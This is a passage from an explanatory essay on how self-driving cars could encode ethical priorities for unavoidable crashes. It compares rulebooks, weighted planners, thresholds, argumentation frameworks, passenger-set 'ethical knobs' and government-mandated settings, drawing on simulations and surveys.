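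Szabo and Modgil are right that unreliable calculations should count for less. Both theories rank the left room higher because of the same unreliable prediction that the blockade will last, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But it would make more sense to correct the prediction. If the blockade might end soon, the insulin will probably save fewer lives, and both theories should give the left room a lower score. If either theory then ranked the right room higher, the robot could go there without overriding a ranking that both theories share.

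The same numbers could describe a car, with braking in place of the left room and driving on in place of the right. Both theories would prefer braking, yet the car would not slow down before hitting the person crossing. A programmer could prevent this by removing any option that every theory ranks below some other option before adjusting the credences.

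## Can a sophisticated rule engine resolve the conflicts?

A rule engine is software that applies explicit rules and priorities to choose among possible actions. A well-designed one automatically rules out driving on without braking, and it never produces a circular ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But it can't settle the disagreement between the fault-first, outsiders-first and occupants-first views, because the same engine can implement any of them if given different priorities.

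The rulebook is the design that best suits this problem. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

### How a rulebook ranks outcomes

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. Censi and colleagues chose this form because a car sometimes has to break a rule for a good reason, and every available outcome may be bad. Rules in this form don't forbid any outcome outright, so the car can always pick the least bad one.

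The verdict can depend on how we measure a violation. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. One car drives at 50 km/h for 20 seconds, and another drives at 70 km/h for 5 seconds. If any speeding counts as 1, the two are equally bad. If the violation is the time spent above the limit, the first car is worse, at 20 against 5. If we multiply that time by the greatest excess over the limit, the second car is worse, at 125 against 100. Censi and colleagues mention all of these measures and think the first isn't very useful. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid someone still slows down. Under a flat ban on striking pedestrians, slowing down before an unavoidable collision wouldn't reduce the violation.

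The rules also have priorities. One rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave their order open. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-priority rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

For $x$ to be at least as good as $y$, it may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ but $y$ isn't at least as good as $x$, then $x$ is strictly better.

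This ranking can never be cyclic. Suppose $x$ were strictly better than $y$, $y$ strictly better than $z$, and $z$ strictly better than $x$. The three outcomes can't tie on every rule, because then none would be strictly better than another. Among the rules on which their scores aren't all equal, pick one that has no other such rule above it. On this rule, $x$ can't do worse than $y$, because only a more important rule could make up for that, and the outcomes tie on all of those. For the same reason, $y$ can't do worse than $z$, and $z$ can't do worse than $x$. All three scores on this rule must therefore be equal, which contradicts how we picked it. The same reasoning excludes longer cycles.

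But the ranking can be incomplete. If $x$ does better on one rule, $y$ does better on another, and the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules, neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a specification can set a few priorities and leave developers free to choose the rest.

### The three-way case in a rulebook

Suppose our car has three rules, which measure the risk of death to uninvolved people, to the car's occupants, and to whoever created the danger.

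| Option | Uninvolved people | Occupants | Creator of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve into the barrier | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Drive on without braking | 0 | 0 | 90% |

If nobody ranks these rules, the rulebook gives the same result as the cautious partial order described earlier. Braking is better than driving on, and every other pair stays unranked. The car can reject driving on, but the rules don't determine which of the other three options it should choose.

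Developers can fill in a rulebook using three operations:

- *Priority refinement* adds a priority between rules that had none, or gives them equal rank.
- *Aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding up their violations. The merged violation must rise whenever either of the original ones does.
- *Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the others.

Censi and colleagues prove that if $x$ was strictly better than $y$ before these operations, it still is afterward. Adding a priority doesn't remove any old one, so the rules that outweighed those on which $x$ does worse still outweigh them. A new rule at the bottom can't count against $x$, because $x$ already does better on a rule above it. If $x$ does worse on a merged rule, it must have done worse on one of the two original rules, so it does better on a rule more important than both.

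Braking therefore stays ranked above continuing to drive, no matter how developers use these operations. But adding a new rule at the top can reverse that order. For example, a top rule against uncomfortable braking would rank continuing to drive above braking.

The three people's rankings are refinements of this rulebook. Fault-first ranks the rules in the table's order. Outsiders-first gives equal rank to the rules about uninvolved people and the creator of the danger, adds their violations together, and ranks the sum above the occupants' risk. Occupants-first ranks the same sum below the occupants' risk. In the next table, the first number in each pair or triple is the violation of the top rule, in percentage points. The option with the lowest first number wins, and later numbers break ties.

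| Person | Brake | Pavement | Barrier | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-first | 0, 0, 40 | 20, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 0 | 0, 0, 90 |
| Outsiders-first | 40, 0 | 20, 0 | 0, 30 | 90, 0 |
| Occupants-first | 0, 40 | 0, 20 | 30, 0 | 0, 90 |

The fault-first car brakes, the outsiders-first car hits the barrier, and the occupants-first car swerves onto the pavement. All three rankings are coherent, and the engine has no basis for preferring one of them. Counting the possible rankings doesn't favor an option either, because the original three rules can be put in six strict orders, and braking, hitting the barrier and swerving each come first in two of them. The proof that cycles are impossible doesn't help, because it covers only a single rulebook, and majority votes among the three people would still produce a cycle.

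Engineers can easily overlook how much they decide when they refine a rulebook. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, assumes "without loss of generality" that developers have already refined the rulebook into a single order from top to bottom. This is mathematically valid because any option that is best after the refinement was also unbeaten before it. But in the three-way case, three options are unbeaten before the refinement, and each endangers a different person. A developer who adds priorities just to make the algorithm run is therefore also choosing which person to endanger.

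### Strict priority and the dog

When rules are ranked in a single order, the ranking is lexicographic, meaning that the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, cognitive scientist Leon Sütfeld asks whether a car that always puts human well-being first would be forbidden to avoid a dog if doing so carried even the slightest chance of mildly injuring a person.

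Under strict priority, it may not. The German commission's rule 7, which puts people above animals and property, has the same consequence if programmers read it literally. The problem extends well beyond dogs, because two paths almost never carry exactly the same estimated risk to people. A top rule about that risk would therefore settle nearly every choice, and the rules below it would rarely affect what the car does, however many the manufacturer wrote.

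Sütfeld and his colleagues prefer a single scale on which every life has a value. They put 105 people in a virtual car and had them choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles included adults, children, dogs, goats and hay bales. The choices showed little consistency when people had one second to decide, but a clear pattern when they had four. With a single scale, a tiny risk to a person can count for less than a dog's life. But enough dogs can also outweigh a person, which people who want strict priority are trying to prevent.

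### Ignoring small differences

Another way to save the dog is to have the engine ignore small differences in risk. Suppose it compares the risk of death first, and if the risks of two options differ by less than 5 in 10,000, it picks the option with less property damage.

| Option | Risk of death per 10,000 | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 1 |

B beats A, because their risks differ by only 4 and B does less damage. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their risks differ by 8. The engine has ranked the options in a circle, as the rule about risks within ten percentage points did earlier. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C, but if it starts with B and C, it chooses A. What the car does could therefore depend on the order in which its planner generates the options.

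Rulebooks avoid this because every option has its own score on every rule. Here, whether B's risk counts depends on which option we compare it with, so the proof doesn't apply.

We can repair the rule by sorting risks into fixed bands. Risks from 0 up to but not including 5 form one band, and risks from 5 up to 10 form the next. A and B are now in the lower band, and C is in the higher one. B ranks first because it does less damage than A, and C ranks last. There is no cycle because each option's band number is a score that doesn't depend on the other options.

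Sorting risks into bands can make a small difference in risk matter more than a large one. Risks of 4.9 and 5.1 fall into different bands, so a difference of 0.2 in 10,000 outweighs any amount of property damage, while the difference between 0 and 4.9, more than twenty times as large, is ignored because both risks are in the same band. The choice of boundaries also affects which option wins. If we move them to 2.5 and 7.5, each option is in its own band and A comes first. Someone has to choose the boundaries, and it's hard to see what could make one choice correct.

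### How much risk is acceptable?

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, uses one boundary per rule. For each rule, a designer chooses a way of measuring risk, $\rho$, and the largest acceptable risk, $\gamma$. The violation of an action $a$ is then

$$\max\{\rho(a) - \gamma,\ 0\}.$$

All risks up to $\gamma$ count as equally good, so lower rules can decide among them. Cycles remain impossible because every action still has its own score. A car could avoid the dog as long as the risk to people stayed acceptable. This form also suits the deontologist in the first section, who wouldn't impose a 20% chance of death on a bystander but might accept a chance of 2 in 100,000.

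Strict priority still applies above the threshold, so if every path in an emergency exceeds the acceptable risk to people, the smallest difference between those risks outweighs everything else. Thresholds therefore work better for ordinary driving than for crashes.

Choosing $\rho$ is a value judgment too. In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car traveling at 15 meters per second approaches a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk. Its top rule is to avoid hitting them, with a collision measured by the square of the impact speed. Staying in its lane comes next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

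| Action | Chance of a collision | Expected violation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by a meter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross, but it also makes any collision less severe. Slowing down is therefore worse on average than maintaining speed, but better in the worst case.

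Even with the same rules in the same order, any of the four actions can be the best choice, depending on what the designer accepts. If the designer accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If the designer looks at the worst case and accepts a violation of 175, the car slows down gently. If the designer accepts no risk of a collision, the car moves over when a meter's deviation is acceptable and stops when it isn't.

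### Weights, defeasible logic and argumentation

Risk-based planners, such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, use weights instead of priorities. This always produces a coherent ranking, and a tiny risk has only a tiny effect. But a large enough gain on a minor concern can outweigh harm on a major one.

A rulebook becomes a weighted sum too if all its rules have equal rank and developers merge them with weights. A manufacturer could also combine the methods, for example by weighing different people's risks against one another in a single top rule and leaving comfort and travel time to lower ones. So the choice between weights and priorities is mostly a choice about which concerns someone is willing to trade off against each other.

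*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism that the principles in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can directly oppose each other. In the three-way case, minimizing total risk favors steering onto the pavement, while holding the crosser responsible favors braking. The planner can still reach a consistent verdict by choosing the option with the lowest weighted sum, but the conflict makes that verdict sensitive to the weights, as it did when a penalty for inequality cancelled out the fault discount.

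Defeasible logic instead allows rules to have exceptions and some rules to be stronger than others. A conclusion holds unless an equally strong or stronger rule supports the opposite. This formalizes Ross's idea that duties can give way, as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child. Two clashing obligations also no longer prove that the car ought to drive on without braking, as they did in classical logic. If two rules clash and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows in the usual versions of defeasible logic.

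That removes the contradiction but can leave the car without an answer. If "stay off the pavement" and "take the option with the lowest chance of death" conflict and are equally strong, the logic supports neither staying off the pavement nor swerving onto it, so the car needs a fallback. If one rule is stronger, the car has its answer, but people disagree about which rule should be stronger. The basic versions also treat a rule as either applying or not, so someone would have to add another rule to distinguish a 40% risk from a 90% one.

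Argumentation frameworks represent a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another. In *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, Jeromela (2019) compares two of them and uses both to analyze a dilemma about self-driving cars. In the original framework, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, all attacks are equally strong. Trevor Bench-Capon's 2002 version attaches a value to each argument, and an attack fails if the attacked argument's value is more important than the attacking argument's.

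Suppose one person argues for braking because it's fair to the bystander, another for the pavement because it saves the most lives, and a third for the barrier because the passenger chose to ride in a dangerous machine. Each argument attacks the other two. In Dung's framework, any one of them can be accepted on its own, but the framework doesn't choose between them. In Bench-Capon's, the argument with the most important value defeats the others. Bench-Capon calls a conclusion objectively acceptable if it holds however people rank the values, and subjectively acceptable if it holds only under some rankings. All three arguments here are only subjectively acceptable, so the framework can't settle the conflict without an agreed ranking, and the unranked rulebook had the same problem. The framework does record the reasons for each option, which a column of weights doesn't.

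### Tests on real and simulated roads

Censi and colleagues tested rulebooks on nuTonomy's research platform, a Renault Zoe. In one experiment, they gave its planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both creeping toward the car. The car was moving at 9.5 meters per second and could brake only moderately, so it couldn't avoid a crash. When all collisions counted the same, it planned to swerve into the opposite lane, where it would have more room to slow down. When collisions that were its own fault ranked above those caused by others, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. Reordering the rules changed which vehicle the car would hit, as it does in the three-way case.

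At the time, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

Recent work shows that software can apply prioritized rules fast enough to drive. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The controller, built at the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, makes a new plan ten times a second. In simulations of 150 scenes recorded by Waymo, it typically took 28 milliseconds per plan and never more than 104.

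It achieves this speed by giving up strict priority. Enforcing the order exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for each tier in every cycle. Hajieghrary and colleagues instead solve one problem in which the tiers have weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. A large enough benefit in a lower tier can therefore outweigh a violation in a higher one. The penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so very small violations add almost no penalty, even in the safety tier.

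The controller complied with safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and about 92% for two simpler planners. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight, the gap between the controller and the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, so the priorities did make a difference. But the controller did worse than the human on some individual rules. Its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on drivable surfaces, mainly in the hardest scenes.

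Because the controller records how far it bends each rule at every step, engineers can check its priorities afterward. It relaxed its minimum distance from other road users in 2.5% of steps and its limit on straying from the route in about 17%. After a crash, an investigator could use this log to see which rules the controller had relaxed.

For highway merging, Wongpiromsarn's algorithm searches for the best maneuver while discarding regions of possible maneuvers that can't contain it. Developers can stop it at any time and get the best maneuver found so far, along with a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible one. In the simulation, avoiding collisions came first, followed by not forcing the vehicle behind to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. Wongpiromsarn departs from Censi and colleagues' theorem by combining the rules about the vehicles in front and behind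 into one that counts only the larger violation. Reducing the smaller violation then makes no difference, so a maneuver that was strictly better under the separate rules can end up tied with a worse one.

Weighted planners have also done well in simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues ran theirs in 2,000 scenarios and compared it with a planner that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks that arose, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the weighted planner, while the car's own risk was about the same. The crashes mostly fit this pattern, but the total harm to road users outside the car was similar with both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They also left out the fault discount, the part of the planner that matters most for a careless pedestrian, because the simulated road users didn't react to the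 car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that risk can look different to each road user. A cyclist may see a car clearly while the car's sensors can barely detect the cyclist, and a collision would hurt the cyclist more. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that considered only the car's risk with one that gave equal weight to the car's risk and everyone else's. The balanced planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only other people's risk produced the most risk overall, which is a warning for anyone who holds the outsiders-first view and would accept any increase in the passenger's risk to reduce the danger outside the car.

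None of these simulations can show whether a ranking is right, but *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people agree with one. The paper turned 19 driving rules into formulas, grouped them into a rulebook, and compared the rulebook's verdicts with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths in 92 scenes. The rulebook matched the majority's preference 80.9% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a statistical model trained on such preferences and about 84% for the typical person.

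No fixed order of the rule groups suited every scene. When Chang and colleagues reordered the groups for each scene, agreement rose to about 86%. In one scene, several pedestrians came very close to the car. The standard rulebook favored swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues think this was because the pedestrians had caused the problem, and they suggest that rulebooks distinguish violations caused by the car from those caused by others. This is some evidence that people want fault to count in everyday driving as well as in crashes, but it comes from a single scene, and the people weren't asked for their reasons.

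### Driving systems without explicit rules

Some driving systems have no list of rules to inspect. A neural network learns to drive from recorded examples or by trial and error in a simulator, and its priorities are spread across millions of numbers. Hajieghrary and colleagues note that such planners handle large amounts of data well, but that it is hard to tell how they treat individual rules.

We can still infer some priorities from behavior. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, apparently putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. They contrast it with a Waymo car in Austin that swerved nearly into oncoming traffic when a scooter rider fell in front of it. But each maneuver is consistent with many possible rankings of priorities, and we can't tell from a single video what either car would have done if a truck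 had been coming the other way.

A rulebook can also be used to test a driving system that doesn't use one. Chang and colleagues used a program to search simulated scenes for situations in which a driving system would break their rules. They tested both a driving policy learned by trial and error and a simple rule-based planner that followed a given path.

| Scenes | Learned policy | Rule-based planner |
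|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 96.9% | 76.6% |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 97.7% | 86.4% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 92.7% | 98.0% |

*Share of simulated runs that broke at least one rule.*

These rates are a poor guide to everyday driving, because the program was searching for failures and the rules include minor ones about clearance and lane position. The learned policy did worse in common scenes and slightly better in near-accidents, so explicit rules alone didn't make the other planner safer. Neither system is close to a commercial robotaxi, but the method would work on one because it needs only a record of where everyone went.

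An examiner of this kind has the same limits as a rule engine. It can show that a learned system sometimes drives on when it could brake, which violates every refinement of our three-rule rulebook. If the system brakes in one version of the three-way case and hits the barrier in another, the examiner can also show that no single order of the rules fits both choices, but not which choice was the mistake.

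### Uncertain perception and vague words

So far, we have assumed that the engine can identify the people involved. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, object that trolley cases assume a car can reliably tell people apart, when even distinguishing people from other obstacles is difficult. They also point out that better sensors cost more. A manufacturer that installs cheaper ones is therefore making an ethical decision, even before anyone writes the engine's rules.

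Strict priority works badly under such doubt. Suppose fault-first's car is 99% sure that the crosser was careless. The other 1% is the chance that the crosser is innocent, perhaps running from an attacker, and so falls under the top rule, which covers uninvolved people. Braking puts the crosser at a 40% risk, so it adds 0.4 percentage points of expected risk under that rule, while hitting the barrier adds none. The engine therefore picks the barrier and exposes the passenger to a 30% risk of death because of a 1% doubt about the crosser.

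An acceptable-risk threshold would stop this. If fault-first allows up to 5 percentage points of expected risk to uninvolved people, the car brakes when the estimated probability that the crosser was careless is at least 87.5%, but hits the barrier at 87%. The threshold then works as a standard of proof for carelessness, which someone has to defend.

They also have to define "careless." Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, proposes a decision model for self-driving cars and lists value-laden terms that still need technical definitions. People can apply a vague word to clear cases and argue about the rest, but software needs a test that gives an answer in every case.

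Even when a phrase is far clearer than "careless", a small change in its definition can affect the verdict. Chang and colleagues' rulebook required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they changed this to require only the car's center to do so, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs of paths, and its agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%.

Suppose a programmer defines a careless pedestrian as one who looks at a phone for at least two seconds before stepping out. Under fault-first's priorities, the car brakes for someone who looked for 2.1 seconds but drives its passenger into the barrier to spare someone who looked for 1.9. The programmer could avoid this abrupt change by measuring carelessness in degrees and giving the pedestrian's risk less weight the more careless they were. But that would trade the pedestrian's safety against other people's, which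 fault-first's strict order was supposed to rule out.

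## Should each owner, the manufacturer or the law set the priorities?

A rule engine can carry out any of our three people's rankings, but somebody has to choose which one, and a vote among the three produces a cycle that can't settle it. A manufacturer could avoid the choice by letting each passenger set the car's priorities, or a government could impose the same priorities on every car. If neither happens, the manufacturer decides.

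### A knob for the passenger

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose a control with three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the egoistic setting, it always protects its passengers. The impartial setting gives every life equal importance, so the car minimizes deaths. A passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when there's a child on board.

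Letting each owner set the priorities is attractive because people with different values don't have to agree. Someone who puts outsiders first can have a car that hits the barrier without making people who put occupants first ride in one. Jason Millar, who invented the tunnel case, thinks designers should leave such choices to users where they reasonably can, because a car that follows its designer's values makes a moral choice on the user's behalf.

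Contissa and colleagues add a legal argument. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger, as long as they didn't cause the danger and the harm is proportionate. A driver who runs over a pedestrian because the only alternative was to swerve and die might therefore escape punishment. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, and lawyers disagree about whether the excuse covers someone who kills one stranger to save another. If the passenger sets the knob, the person who chose is also the one in danger, so the excuse might apply again. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and would presumably pay more for insurance on the egoistic setting.

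This treats the passenger's choice as if it happened during the emergency. A driver heading for a cliff is in danger when he chooses, but someone turning a knob in a parked car isn't. Contissa and colleagues accept a similar point elsewhere. They think a human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians, rather than swerving into one passer-by, may be able to argue that he merely let them die. They deny that defense to anyone who decides the car's behavior in advance. It's not clear why deciding in advance should remove that defense but not the passenger's.

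They also describe a knob with a continuous range of settings, because real crashes involve risks rather than certain deaths. At position $x$, the passenger's life has weight $x$ and anyone else's has weight $1-x$. The car takes the option with the lowest weighted risk of death. In the three-way case, the scores are as follows.

| Option | Score | Knob at 0.3 | Knob at 0.5 | Knob at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
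| Brake in lane | $0.4(1-x)$ | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | $0.2(1-x)$ | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Swerve into the barrier | $0.3x$ | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

At positions below 0.4 the car hits the barrier, and above 0.4 it swerves onto the pavement. It never brakes in lane, because it gives the crosser and the bystander the same weight and the crosser's risk is twice as high. A passenger who puts fault first can't get the behaviour they want at any position.

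Contissa and colleagues think the knob shouldn't affect choices between people outside the car, where the car should minimize deaths. Whoever designs the knob has therefore already decided that a pedestrian's carelessness doesn't count. A second knob could let passengers decide how much fault matters, but they would then be choosing which of two strangers to endanger, without the excuse of being in danger themselves.

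Someone also has to decide how far the knob can turn. At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave the limit to each legal system. They add, citing Lin's *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014), that a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the passenger.

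### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people would be better off if governments took the choice of priorities away from them. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, presents their example of three people, two in one car and one in another, where each person is equally likely to be the one traveling alone. The cars meet in a crash that must kill everyone in one of them. If every car protects its own occupants, the pair and the lone traveler are equally likely to die, so an average of 1.5 people die. If every car minimizes deaths, only the lone traveler dies.

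People might not reach the better arrangement on their own. If chance decides which car can steer away and sacrifice itself, we can work out the risk of death for Johanna, one of the three travelers.

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimizes deaths | Everyone else protects their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protect occupants | 17% | 50% |

Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car is the one that can steer away, since a car carrying two people saves them on either setting. But whatever the others do, she is safer if her car protects her. The same is true for everyone else, so they all end up with a 50% risk when they could all have had 33%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. Gogoll and Müller propose a government standard for all cars, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings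 for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The argument works because Johanna is as likely to be in one car as in the other. It is weaker for crashes between cars and pedestrians, because some people walk everywhere and others hardly walk at all. It also doesn't help with the three-way case. There, choosing the pavement leads to the fewest expected deaths and poses no risk to the passenger, so a selfish passenger has no reason to resist the standard. The fault-first objection to the standard is about the bystander, and a prisoner's dilemma among drivers doesn't address it.

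"Minimize the harm" is also ambiguous, so a government would have to specify which rule it meant. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, going straight on gives one pedestrian a 90% risk of death, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% risk. Going straight on means fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1.8. But the philosopher Derek Leben has proposed that cars should do the best they can for whoever would be worst off. A car that followed his rule would swerve, because the highest risk anyone faced would then be 60% instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues reply that someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be should prefer going straight on, which gives them a 22.5% risk of death overall, to swerving, which gives them a 45% risk. That seems right if they are equally likely to be any of the four.

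### Would people buy the car?

A mandatory setting might put people off self-driving cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, only 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, so there is little support here for hitting the barrier in the three-way case.

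People approved of such a car more than they wanted to buy one. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave killing the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimized casualties.

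People didn't want the government to set the priorities either. In the sixth survey, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a car that might have to sacrifice its passengers. The median rating was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimize casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and they warn that by delaying a safer technology, regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents.

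Some invented figures show how easily that could happen. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would cause 100 deaths, self-driving cars would cause 10, and a mandatory setting would reduce that to 9.5. If the setting led just one driver in a hundred to keep driving instead of switching to a self-driving car, it would add about 0.9 deaths, more than the 0.5 it would prevent.

But the participants earned 25 cents for rating a product that nobody could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap might not last. A commentary also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* objects to the purchase questions and proposes asking people both what they would buy and what they'd want others to buy. The fourth survey came close to doing that, and the gap remained.

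Later studies mostly found the same gap. According to *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), participants in an online study by Joo and Kim rated cars that save the most lives as more ethical, but they trusted selfish cars more and were willing to pay extra for them. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* also reports a significant difference between how people think cars should be designed and which cars they intend to buy.

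In the clearest exception, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. They offered one program that always saved the most people, one that always saved the car's occupants, one that always saved the pedestrians, and a random choice.

| Question | Britain: most popular answer | Japan: most popular answer |
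|---|---|---|
| What should every car do? | Save the most (55.3%) | Save pedestrians (54.6%) |
| What would you buy? | Save the most (45.7%) | Save pedestrians (56.9%) |
| What if young family members often ride in the car? | Save occupants (57%) | Save occupants (40.2%) |
| What if young family members are often pedestrians? | Save pedestrians (50%) | Save pedestrians (74.3%) |

In Japan, more than half the participants would buy a car that put pedestrians ahead of its occupants. So the social dilemma depends on where car buyers live and whom they imagine in the car. A single setting for both countries would also suit one much better than the other.

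Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that offering a choice would get the most people to use self-driving cars. Before learning about the programs, 74% of the British participants and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy a self-driving car. With the most acceptable mandatory setting, that fell to 47% in Britain and 60% in Japan. About 77% in Britain and 79% in Japan were likely to buy under at least one of the three settings, which suggests that a choice could recover most of the lost buyers. But participants answered each question imagining that every car had the same program. Someone willing to ride in a car that protects its passengers might feel differently about walking through a city where many other people's cars do the same.

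All these questions are about deaths, and people may be more generous with small risks. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey about everyday traffic, in which participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

### When nobody owns the car

Waymo's passengers hire a car for a single trip instead of buying one, and they might never learn how it ranks them against a pedestrian. That removes much of the purchase problem, because the stakes on one trip are tiny. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians imply at most one three-way case per 39 million miles. Even at that rate, a promise never to hit the barrier would improve a passenger's chance of surviving a five-mile trip by only about 1 in 26 million, so a sensible passenger would care more about the fare. But a news story about a taxi that killed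 its passenger could frighten people far more than the odds justify, and Bonnefon and colleagues expect rare cases to have that kind of influence.

Hiring also changes the prisoner's dilemma. If one company runs both cars in Johanna's crash, its customers are in both, so it has good reason to prefer the program that gives them a 33% risk over the one that gives them 50%, even without a government forcing it to. The dilemma returns when rival companies share the road, since each could advertise that its cars put its own customers first. A company also has a weaker commercial reason to protect pedestrians, who aren't paying for the trip.

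The legal case for the knob also gets weaker. If the taxi company chooses the setting, the person choosing is no longer in the car, so the legal excuse for saving one's own life is as doubtful as it was for the programmer. The company could put the knob in its app, but according to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), people who wanted to customize a robotaxi's driving mode also worried about being liable if it then crashed. Their worry is reasonable, because someone who taps "protect me" while waiting for a taxi hasn't thought about the choice carefully enough to be held responsible for a death.

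### People who chose no setting

Suppose each of our three people's rankings is used in a third of all cars. Someone who steps out carelessly might then meet a car that brakes in lane, one that swerves onto the pavement or one that hits the barrier, depending on who is riding in it. Each car is consistent with its passenger's values, but the cars treat identical pedestrians differently. If a uniform rule makes every car brake, identical pedestrians get identical treatment, but the people who put outsiders first or occupants first still think the rule is wrong and have to ride in cars that follow it.

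Bystanders can also object that they never agreed to personal settings. Bracanović, following Kant, says we may use people as a means only if they have agreed to it or we can reasonably presume that they would. A pizza driver agrees to deliver a pizza, but we can't presume that he would agree to be run over so that a passenger's car avoids a truck. Many passengers would apparently sacrifice a stranger this way. In a poll Bracanović cites, 64% of participants would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. Charging higher insurance premiums for selfish settings doesn't answer the objection, because richer passengers could then buy priority over pedestrians.

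Pedestrians can at least vote on a mandatory rule. Bracanović doesn't think that is enough, because a majority can be wrong and a rule that sacrifices some people to save more still uses them as a means. He also thinks such a rule could cause widespread fear, like the philosopher John Harris's imaginary lottery in which a computer picks healthy people to be killed for their organs. That comparison seems overdrawn, because the lottery would add a new danger to ordinary life, whereas human drivers already endanger people on pavements. Cars that crashed much less often would make those people safer overall, even if a few swerved into them.

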